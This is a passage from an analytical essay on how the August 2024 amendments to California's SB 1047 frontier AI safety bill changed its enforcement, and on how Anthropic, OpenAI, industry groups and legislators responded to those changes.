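- Critical harm no longer included harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gives the example of a malicious user who could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help.

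### What the amendments added

With the Division gone, the bill relied more on public disclosure. The July text would have required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports to the state, which would have published only summaries of its findings. The August text required developers to publish both documents, with redactions allowed only to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. Journalists, researchers and rival companies could then have compared developers' promises.

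The August amendments made the audit requirements stricter and moved the start of annual audits from 2028 in the July text to 2026. The overview doesn't mention the new date, but two extra years of audits were a real burden for a company that expected to train a covered model soon. The amendments also required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for auditors by the start of 2027, whereas the Division would have offered only guidance. Because audits were due to begin a year earlier, the first ones might have taken place before those rules existed.

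Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could now face civil penalties. The drafting was again careless, because one part of the penalty clause cites the paragraph on publishing audit reports instead of the one that bans false reports. But a broader part covers auditors who intentionally or recklessly break the audit rules, so the state could probably still have punished deliberate misrepresentation.

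Some definitions also became tougher. The July wording on cyberattacks covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack, but did not clearly cover one that carried out the attack itself. The August text named both. The exception for publicly available information narrowed to information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a recipe for a weapon. Each paper might be public, but an ordinary person could not have combined them that way.

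The amendments also widened the ban on using dangerous models. In July it covered commercial and public use, and by 22 August it covered every use except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. The change would have barred a company from using a dangerous model internally to write software or run its business, even if it kept the model from the public.

### How much weaker the bill became

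Wiener and the sponsors presented the amendments as improvements that left the bill's purpose intact. According to Calvin, limiting the fines narrowed liability "in a manner that still protects public safety". He also describes the bill as "light-touch" from its earliest stages. Wiener's office used the same label for the final version, so it is little help in judging how much the bill had changed.

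Others thought the amendments conceded more. The day after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people believed the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. Consumer Watchdog called the bill "watered down" in its headline, but reported in the text that the bill's framework was still intact after changes that included several recommendations from Anthropic.

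The amendments barely addressed Chau's main objection, that the bill targeted AI research instead of misuse. Developers still had to plan for misuse, test for it and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk, so anyone who objected to those duties in July had nearly the same reason to object in late August.

Enforcement of those duties changed much more. A developer that followed the rules would have had similar work under both versions, though the August version required earlier audits and more public disclosure. A developer whose violation injured people would have faced the same maximum fines under both. The amendments would have mainly helped developers that broke the rules without causing harm.

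Because the bill was about rare disasters, fines that depend on harm or an imminent threat would seldom apply. Most companies that skip a safety test will not cause a catastrophe. If one did, the fine would be small compared with the damage. The maximum for a first violation involving a $100 million model was $10 million, or 2 percent of the $500 million in damage that would make a cyberattack a critical harm. Courts could also award damages, but a company might not have enough money to pay them after a disaster. Fines for harmless breaches would have given companies a reason to be careful before anything went wrong.

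Publicity and injunctions would have made up for some of this loss. A company that ignored its published protocol would have risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The Attorney General could also have tried to stop a dangerous release earlier than the July text allowed. But both remedies would have depended on someone noticing the problem, and the amendments had removed the office best placed to notice it.

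The amendments kept most of the safety duties and made several of them stricter, so "gutted" would be too strong a word. But they substantially weakened the state's ability to enforce those duties before anyone was hurt.

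## Who moved toward the bill after the August changes

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the clearest case of an organisation that changed its view of SB 1047 because of the amendments. It named its conditions in July, Wiener met many of them in August, and the company's next letter was much more favourable, though it still did not formally support the bill. Most of those who endorsed the bill after 15 August gave reasons that had little to do with the amendments.

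### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company agreed with the bill's aims but did not support the existing text. It thought that AI systems would probably soon become capable of catastrophic harm, and that companies had too little incentive to manage the risk on their own.

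Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", under which developers would have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. The company already had a similar document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic had applied the policy to two major product launches and considered the burden reasonable for any company that could spend $100 million on training a model.

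Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state takes a developer to court for breaking the rules before any harm has occurred. The company argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to set the rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily choose the wrong standards, and companies would then have to follow them.

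Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would not judge the contents in advance. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts don't blame the manufacturer of a terrorist's laptop because it has no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer should have a duty to try.

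Liability deters a company less when the damage could exceed what it can pay. A developer worth $20 billion could lose no more in a $400 billion disaster than in a $20 billion one. Anthropic did not discuss this limit in its letter, although the bill was about disasters that could bankrupt a developer.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener made every change it had proposed. If he made only some of them, it said it "may or may not" support the result. It blamed much of the opposition on provisions outside the bill's core safety measures, and thought that a bill without them could win wider support.

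### Which requests Wiener granted

The table compares Anthropic's requests with the text the California Legislature sent to Newsom. "Model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Anthropic's request | Result | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted | Some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Let that agency raise the computing threshold | Partly granted | The agency could also lower it |
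| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted | Fines on developers required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions were available for any breach |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted | One of four factors |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Granted | An ordinary statement of compliance |
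| Remove uniform pricing | Granted | No pricing rules |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | A $10 million floor and a computing threshold, but no 10 percent rule |
| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly granted | No mention of deletion, but courts could order any appropriate relief |
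| Relax the demand for precise, repeatable test plans | Partly granted | Details due before use instead of before training |
| Remove wording that might block outside testing of an untested model | Granted | An exception for "reasonable evaluation" |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the state | Partly granted | Publication required, but some documents still went to the Attorney General |
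| Remove the know-your-customer rule | Refused | Rule kept, with lower fines |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Refused | Protection also covered reports of dangerous models where nobody had broken a law |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly granted | Contractors needed no reporting system but still could not silence or punish staff |
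| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Refused | 72 hours |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop its catch-all clause | Refused | Definition kept the clause, and the bill had only a narrow exception for federal contracts |

Wiener fully granted five of these sixteen requests, partly granted seven and refused four. The count is only a rough guide, because the requests differed greatly in importance. Anthropic cared most about pre-harm enforcement and the Frontier Model Division, and Wiener made large concessions on both. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he acknowledged that the amendments did not include everything the company asked for.

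The final bill arguably conceded more on fines than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic would have let the state act against a developer that ignored its own protocol or lied about it, even before any harm occurred, though the company did not specify the penalties. Under the final text, neither violation would have led to a fine for the developer unless it caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill conceded less than Anthropic wanted on injunctions, because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce any of the bill's duties.

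Opponents had made the perjury provision a major public issue, but Anthropic listed it under "minor changes", so its removal is unlikely to explain much of the company's change of view.

Anthropic's fine-tuning request was less self-serving than most. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, it would have set the fine-tuning threshold at $100 million. Fewer companies that modified the model would have become its legal developer, so the original developer would have been responsible for more of the modified copies.

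The newsletter post *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published the day after the announcement, similarly concluded that Anthropic appeared to have got most of the changes it requested. It also cited the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, who named three main requests that Wiener had refused: weaker whistleblower protections, no know-your-customer rule, and optional audits. The July letter supports the first two but contains no request about audits.

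### The August letter

On the day the amendments were announced, Anthropic said only that it would review the new language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Six days later, on 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. He described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said it had improved so much that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", although he added that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

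Amodei thought the bill's main benefit was requiring every large developer to have a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies still had no protocol, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. He also expected the threat of liability to push companies to invest more in safety research. The cost of compliance now looked manageable for companies like Anthropic, and Anthropic's earlier worries about innovation had been "greatly reduced".

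Amodei had reservations about the bill's remaining provisions for enforcement before harm occurred. Auditors bound by the Government Operations Agency's rules would judge whether a developer had met all its duties, including reasonable care, so the agency might have been able to use audits to impose the detailed standards that Anthropic had opposed in July. Amodei did not expect this, but he thought the wording was ambiguous enough to cause concern.

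Amodei also called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach", though he accepted that it was much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers. He listed three provisions that Wiener had kept despite requests in July to change them: the know-your-customer rule, the short deadline for incident reports and the broad whistleblower protections. All three remained after the final amendments of 22 August. He thought the state could keep these burdens manageable if it applied the law with restraint.

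The letter assessed the bill favourably but did not endorse it. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it, and he also gave general advice on AI regulation that would apply whether or not the bill became law. The July letter had stated a formal position in its subject line, but the August letter had none. In its report on the veto, Fortune (2024) wrote that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill.

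The Los Angeles Times loosely counted Anthropic among the supporters when the bill passed the Legislature. Senator Scott Wiener's office was more careful. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* quotes researchers and the bill's sponsors but does not mention Anthropic, although the company's endorsement would have been well worth advertising. When Anthropic did back a Wiener bill a year later, it put the word "endorsing" in the headline (Anthropic, 2025).

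Anthropic's formal position in August was closest to neutral, though its opinion of the bill was more favorable. The letter suggests that the company stopped short of formal support because it was unsure of its judgement and because Wiener had refused several of its requests. In July it had promised support only if it got every change it asked for, so it was not obliged to go further.

The two letters are strong evidence that concessions can change minds, because Anthropic assessed the bill before and after the amendments and credited them for its better opinion. The letters do not show whether Wiener could have won an endorsement by granting every request, because he did not grant them all. Anthropic could have expected him to refuse some, in which case it risked little by promising its support.

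Amodei also warned that people might come to associate the prevention of AI catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules", which he considered one of the worst things that could happen to the field. He thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process". The uniform pricing rule, which Wiener kept until August, fits this explanation well. The California Chamber of Commerce's opposition is harder to explain this way, since it continued after Wiener changed provisions the Chamber had complained about.

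### Who else came out in favour

Samuel Hammond, a fellow at a centrist think tank, is the clearest example of an opponent the amendments won over. According to *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, he had opposed the bill but called it "very reasonable" in response to the August changes. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also praised the amendments and wrote that they "further" addressed his two main concerns, which suggests that earlier amendments had already helped. Both men gave the changes as their reason, but neither spoke for a company that would have had to comply with the bill.

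Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, was a far more prominent supporter. On 26 August he posted that California should probably pass the bill, although it was "a tough call". According to Fortune (2024), he cited the risk to the public and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. He did not mention the amendments. The milder text may have made his decision easier, but his stated reason would have applied equally to the July version.

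On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, which was the original case for the bill. They also stood to gain from its whistleblower protections, which Anthropic had tried to narrow. Wiener's refusal to narrow them may have mattered more to these employees than his concessions.

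Some startups also supported the bill, though it is hard to tell whether the amendments influenced them. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported support from "various AI startups" and from Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, but did not say when or why they decided to support it. Most startups would never have trained a covered model, so they risked little by supporting either version.

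The most famous researchers to support the bill were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton said the risks were serious enough to need "legislation with real teeth", which does not suggest he wanted weaker enforcement. Bengio called the bill a positive and reasonable step. Neither man credited the August changes in these statements.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill did "remarkably little" considering how fiercely people were fighting over it. He wrote that a company could be sued if it failed to take reasonable precautions and its model then caused a catastrophe. His summary leaves out injunctions, but it fits the August limits on fines much better than the July text. The amendments therefore made his argument easier to defend, even if they were not what persuaded him.

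The bill also gained support from groups with no stake in the details of AI regulation. ParentsTogether Action (2024), an advocacy organisation for families, wrote to Newsom on 17 September about new threats to children's safety and compared AI with social media. Its argument did not depend on the removal of the Frontier Model Division or the perjury provision.

Microsoft told KQED in August that it had taken no position on the bill and would prefer a federal law, but would keep working with Wiener. Without an earlier statement to compare it with, this one is not evidence that the amendments changed Microsoft's position.

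### Whether a narrower bill won wider backing

Anthropic's prediction held up poorly among organised opponents. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress and at least seven other organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling it "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the changes, according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. Their opposition therefore took the amendments into account.

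The open-source community gave a mixed response. Buterin was pleased, but Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a few leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. *SB 1047 is Amended*, a critical newsletter post, argued that the bill's liability rules would still make it very hard to release the most advanced models openly. Anthropic's proposal still relied mainly on liability, so adopting all of its amendments would not have resolved that objection.

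In Anthropic's defence, Wiener adopted only part of its plan, and the company had written only that a narrower bill *could* broaden support. The amendments also came less than two weeks before the Assembly vote, which gave large organisations little time to change a formal position. But Wiener had granted the requests most likely to win over opponents, including removing the Frontier Model Division, the perjury provision and the uniform pricing requirement. None of the four requests he refused outright concerned a provision that had dominated the public campaign against the bill. A longer deadline for incident reports seems unlikely to have won over trade groups that still opposed the bill after the larger concessions.

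The new endorsements don't support the prediction either. Supporters had the most reason to speak up in those weeks whatever the text contained, because the bill was approaching its final votes and then the governor's decision. Anthropic, Hammond and Buterin explicitly responded to the amendments, but Musk, the AI employees and ParentsTogether Action gave reasons that would have applied at least as well to a stronger bill.

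### The dispute over Anthropic's role

Many people who wanted strong AI regulation were angry with Anthropic because they had expected a company that emphasised safety to defend the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared its proposal to banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials. He also accused the company of proposing changes that fell under the jurisdiction of every legislative committee, which could have given each committee another chance to kill the bill. But after 15 August, the bill went to the Assembly floor without another policy hearing.

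In its July letter, Anthropic argued that deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". Cohen objected to this, calling it "jaw-dropping". His reaction is understandable, because the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be members of the public, who had no say in the developer's choice.

Another difficulty is that, by Anthropic's own estimates, the dangers could have arrived before the rules. In August, Amodei warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. He thought detailed safety rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had better established practices. Anthropic could reply that bad rules might be worse than none, since they would divert effort from measures that worked. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and revise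 them often, but it does not clearly justify waiting for harm before enforcing them.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's sincerity as well as its arguments. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had recently joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 1047. Membership alone does not prove that Anthropic wanted the bill to fail, since companies often disagree with their trade groups. But it associated Anthropic with a lobby against the bill while the company was presenting itself as a possible supporter.

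Anthropic had commercial reasons both to oppose the bill and to support it. It would have benefited from avoiding fines and state-approved standards. But it already had a safety policy, so a law requiring every large developer to adopt one would have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost rivals without one.

Some supporters of the bill defended the amendments. thezvi wrote that Anthropic was behind many of the August changes and that a few of them weakened the bill's protections somewhat, but described them as compromises that addressed real objections. Wiener had told KQED that he was not interested in passing "a symbolic bill" and would refuse amendments that made it weak. When he announced the August changes, he called Anthropic's accepted proposals "very reasonable".

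Anthropic bears much, but not all, of the responsibility for weakening enforcement. It asked for that change more clearly than any other, but others had also complained about premature enforcement, and Wiener arguably went further on fines than Anthropic had proposed.

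## Who stayed opposed, and what they objected to

The amendments won over few of the bill's organised opponents. The main trade associations kept lobbying against it, and OpenAI formally declared its opposition six days after Wiener announced his largest concessions. Some of the remaining objections concerned duties that he could have dropped or narrowed, but no amendment could have satisfied opponents who thought that no state should regulate frontier AI.

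### The opponents before and after 15 August

The first list of opponents, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) recorded in April, contained nine associations and no AI developers. Chamber of Progress, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the Software and Information Industry Association represented technology companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the California Manufacturers and Technology Association represented business more generally. The other three were the Association of National Advertisers, the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, and the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it sees as excessive lawsuits.

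In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) still listed all nine as opponents, along with ten newcomers. Two of the ten, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had an obvious interest in AI, but most of the others, such as the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, did not. These others were probably following the Chamber's lead, so some might have dropped their opposition if the Chamber had.

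The July list included more than a hundred outright opponents. Later official lists may be out of date, so the opponents' own statements are better evidence for the period after 15 August.

On 23 August, in a lobbying notice titled *FLOOR ALERT*, the California Chamber and its allies urged Assembly members to vote no. The Computer and Communications Industry Association posted the notice on its website, and Chamber of Progress later joined the request for a veto. So at least three of the original nine were still campaigning after the amendments, and nothing suggests that the other six had withdrawn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby that had not been on the April or June lists, had also asked Newsom for a veto on 22 August in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

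OpenAI had no registered position in July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE" on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024), the same day Amodei wrote his favourable letter about the bill. Kwon mentioned months of discussions with Wiener's staff, so the company may have opposed the bill privately before then. He named the Board of Frontier Models but not the abolished Frontier Model Division, which suggests he was working from the amended text.

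Meta also hardened its public position. The July analysis had listed it under "concerns". In early August its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that Meta shared Wiener's goals but found the bill very hard to "red line and fix". Meta declined to discuss the amendments when Wiener announced them. The Los Angeles Times named Meta among the opponents in its report on the veto, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

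The dated statements from three other prominent critics predate the amendments. Google's position in July was "oppose unless amended", and LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reported Google's view that the bill fundamentally misunderstood the industry. Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 100 startups in June. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a detailed legal critique on 2 August. These statements show what each critic wanted changed, but not what it thought of the amendments.

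It is also hard to tell whether academic critics stayed opposed. Before the amendments, faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at several University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, according to CalChamber (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said after the amendments that he still opposed it, but he spoke for himself, so his statement does not show what the University of California signatories thought of the new text.

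Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives also opposed the bill. On 15 August, before the committee amended it, they asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, still opposed the amended version. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Eshoo was a former member. In a letter to the Assembly's Speaker dated 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements" but urged the Legislature to reject the bill. They attached a memo about the amendments from the science committee's staff.

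| Opponent | Before 15 August | After 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber coalition | Opposed from April | Opposed; urged Assembly members to vote no |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed from April | Opposed; asked for a veto |
| OpenAI | No registered position in July | Opposed |
| Meta | "Concerns" in July | Opposed |
| Lofgren | Asked the Legislature to set the bill aside | Opposed, while praising the amendments |
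| Wald | Opposed | Opposed |

### How far the amendments answered the objections

The table groups the main objections by what the August amendments did about them. Objections in the third group concerned particular provisions that Wiener could have changed without abandoning the bill, while those in the last group would have applied to any state law imposing safety duties on frontier developers.

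| Result | Objection | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Criminal liability through perjury | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Met | No cost floor for fine-tuned models | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Partly met | Wide official discretion over computing thresholds | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Partly met | Heavy penalties and orders to delete models | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Partly met | Responsibility for other people's misuse | CalChamber, Y Combinator, Lofgren |
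| Partly met | Burdens on open models | Meta, Wald, Lofgren and Eshoo, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Left standing | Know-your-customer rule | CalChamber |
| Left standing | Breadth of "critical harm" | CalChamber |
| Left standing | Use of computing power to decide which models to cover | CalChamber |
| Beyond amendment | Regulation belongs at the federal level | OpenAI, CalChamber, Lofgren and Eshoo, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
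| Beyond amendment | The law should punish misuse, not regulate the technology | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Beyond amendment | The science is too immature for binding rules | Lofgren and Eshoo |

On paper, Andreessen Horowitz gained the most from the amendments. It had argued that an officer required to swear to the size of a model's risks might be prosecuted for omitting one, so lawyers would tell companies to list every danger they could think of. The state would then learn very little from the certificates. Wiener removed that problem when he dropped the perjury provision. He also dropped the references to court-ordered shutdown and deletion, and the advisory committee on open-source AI, which the firm feared would write extra rules for open models.

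The firm's claim that the bill would soon cover many startups was weaker. The firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning, not to a model's original training. It also pointed to startups that had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted only the computing cost of training a single model. The new $10 million floor addressed the firm's narrower complaint that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost.

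The California Chamber acknowledged progress on perjury and on "the timing of training", by which it probably meant the rule that developers specify their tests in advance. But it said the amendments failed to address the vast majority of its core concerns.

### Misuse and open models

Many of the bill's critics objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. In their June letter, Y Combinator and the startups argued that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned of indefinite liability for "adversarial re-training", in a statement on Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The California Chamber compared the bill to making an engine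 designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine.

That comparison overstates what the bill required. The August text required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and did not make them automatically liable for every harm. But the Chamber was right that the duty covered misuse by other people. If someone illegally built a weapon with a model's help, the developer might also have broken the law under SB 1047.

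This mattered most for open models. Suppose a company trains a covered model and publishes its weights, and a stranger spends $1 million fine-tuning it on data about pathogens. The stranger has not reached the $10 million floor and so does not become the model's legal developer. If the model then helps the stranger cause a mass-casualty attack, the state could ask whether the original company took reasonable care before releasing it. (The apparent drafting mistake in the definition of a derivative would have given the company another defence.)

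A company that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious use, refuse requests and close accounts. Once it publishes them, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers, so its main chance to take precautions is before release. If its tests showed that cheap fine-tuning could enable the model to give serious help with weapons, the bill might have barred it from publishing the weights. Meta had a great deal at stake. Users had downloaded Llama 3, its latest family of open models, 20 million times in about four months, according to the Los Angeles Times. None of those models was large enough for the bill to cover, but a successor might have been.

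Wiener could have gone further by protecting developers from liability for misuse if they had followed their published protocols, or by setting a much lower threshold for moving responsibility to the person who fine-tuned the model. Either change would have helped open developers but weakened the main reason for testing a model's resistance to misuse, since the original developer is often the only party able to prevent misuse. A full exemption for open models would have been worse, because a company could have escaped its duties under the bill by publishing its most dangerous model.

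In an earlier letter, dated 7 August, Lofgren accepted that the risks of releasing dangerous models openly might justify precautions, but thought current evidence pointed against them (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited a July federal report that had recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. Her objection was closely tied to the bill's purpose, because she and Wiener disagreed partly about how dangerous such models were, and better drafting could not have settled that.

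Other critics of the bill's treatment of open models wanted smaller changes. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) in July that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but objected that the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers. Separate duties for non-commercial developers might have satisfied that complaint without exempting large companies.

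### Provisions Wiener could have changed

The California Chamber objected that the know-your-customer rule would make cloud companies collect personal information and guess what their customers intended, and it predicted that customers would leave American providers. The required records, which providers had to keep for seven years, included the customer's identity, payment details, contact information and internet addresses. However, a cloud company probably already knows who is spending enough to train a covered model.

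Wiener could have removed this rule without weakening the developer's own safety duties much, and Anthropic had asked him to. But the Chamber's coalition may not have thought much about the current version. The Chamber's notice quoted the bill's test as whether a customer intended "to deploy a covered model", although the Assembly privacy committee had replaced "deploy" with "train" two months earlier.

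The Chamber also claimed that "critical harm" covered automated phishing campaigns. An ordinary campaign would have caused far less damage than the definition required, although phishing could be a step in an attack that did qualify. The Chamber had a stronger argument for calling the definition broad because it included a catch-all clause, which Anthropic had also asked Wiener to delete.

The Chamber questioned the "reasonable care" standard, asking whether a company could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out someone using it to build a weapon. In principle it could, because reasonable care has never meant removing all risk. But the concern has some merit when the possible harm is enormous, because even a very small probability could justify expensive precautions. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of $500 billion in damage has an expected cost of $50 million.

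The Chamber's complaint about computing power is harder to take at face value. In August it criticised the bill for using computing power and cost, rather than a model's capabilities, to decide which models to cover, but its coalition had attacked the bill's original performance test, which Wiener then deleted. The two objections would be consistent if the coalition wanted a clearer test of capability, but it did not propose one in August.

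Both the Chamber and Andreessen Horowitz objected to the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch". Andreessen Horowitz read the July text as covering every copy of a covered model, including those the developer did not control. That reading is doubtful, because the June committee text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. A plain statement that downloaded copies were exempt could have ended the argument, but it would not have helped cloud companies, which had a separate duty to be able to shut down the computers a customer was using to train a covered model.

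### Whether a state should regulate frontier AI

OpenAI opposed the bill almost entirely on the grounds that the federal government, rather than California, should do the regulating. Kwon argued that biological, chemical and nuclear threats were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had expertise California lacked. He wrote that states would dilute that expertise by hiring from the same small pool of specialists. He also thought a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China. In his view, states could still regulate narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

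Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic. This was close to the truth, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the board only to argue that a state should not be in charge of them, and he did not ask for any change to the text. But Wiener went too far when he added that OpenAI had accepted the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", because Kwon had supported only the intent behind some of the bill's provisions.

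Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act, but doubted that it would. He pointed out that California could never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. His doubt gets some support from the three bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI backed. Kwon described one as supporting the federal AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to research resources, and the third as funding education. He did not describe any of them as requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

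Lofgren and Eshoo had a better answer to the comparison with privacy. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against attempts in Congress to override them, so they did not oppose state regulation in general. They thought AI was different because the federal interest was large and because a state law would not work. If California restricted an open model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could still download it. Instead, they proposed federal controls on the physical materials and tools needed to make weapons.

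Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies could escape the bill by leaving California, because nothing in it tied its duties to business in the state and courts presume that state laws stop at the border. Wiener could have reduced that problem by expressly covering anyone who offered a model to Californians. The option to leave is a serious limit on what one state can do about open models, but it applies less to the largest companies. Many of them were based in California or wanted to sell there, and a company might have preferred one safety programme to a separate one for each state.

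Andreessen Horowitz also made a broader constitutional argument against the bill. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. The firm argued that SB 1047 had almost no benefits, since federal law already banned attacks with biological weapons and large-scale hacking. On that view, lightening the bill's duties would hardly have answered the objection. A supporter would answer that those federal laws punish attackers, while SB 1047 aimed to stop developers from carelessly making attacks easier.

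### Whether they would have opposed any version

Some of the bill's supporters could reasonably conclude that the opponents would never have accepted a compromise. The California Chamber told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. OpenAI asked for no amendments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and did not mention that Wiener had just rewritten parts of it. To support its position, it cited statements that two members of Congress, Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had made before 15 August.

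The opponents' changing arguments also fit this explanation. In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren had criticised the immature science, the burden on open models and the shutdown requirement, but had not argued that states should defer to Congress. On 19 August, she and Eshoo left out the shutdown requirement and made federal authority one of their main reasons for opposing the bill. Lofgren may have always believed that argument, but the amendments had clearly not reduced her opposition to a short list of drafting problems.

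Wiener also faced conflicting demands. Andreessen Horowitz wanted assurance that the bill would not cover startups. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators and protect their dominance, so they wanted a way for small firms to meet the same requirements. Wiener could not broaden the bill without alarming the investors or narrow it without strengthening the congresswomen's objection.

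The industry's conduct a year later offers some further support. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the industry was again objecting to a frontier AI bill from Wiener, SB 53, which would have developers write and publish their own safety protocols. But a legislative committee had just added mandatory audits, so the objections do not prove that the industry would have fought the bill without them.

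This explanation does not fit every opponent. Google, Answer.AI, the software trade group BSA and California Life Sciences were all officially "oppose unless amended". They might have asked for changes that Wiener could never have accepted, but they had left open the possibility of becoming neutral. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections and the planned public computing cluster, and they praised the new requirement to publish safety documents. They might well have supported a bill containing only those parts.

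Y Combinator did not oppose all state technology laws. It later co-sponsored a California bill in the 2025–26 session that would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products, according to a California Legislature analysis. The other sponsor was Economic Security California Action, one of the groups behind SB 1047. Startups stood to gain from the bill because it applied only to platforms worth at least $1 trillion, so Y Combinator may simply prefer laws that burden other companies.

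### Whether the concessions missed what mattered

The other explanation is that Wiener made the wrong concessions. The perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division were good targets for a public campaign, but removing them did little for a company whose business depended on releasing open models, which still had to consider what strangers might do with its weights. Wald made a similar complaint about the amendments, and Lofgren and Eshoo thought the bill would still push companies towards closed models.

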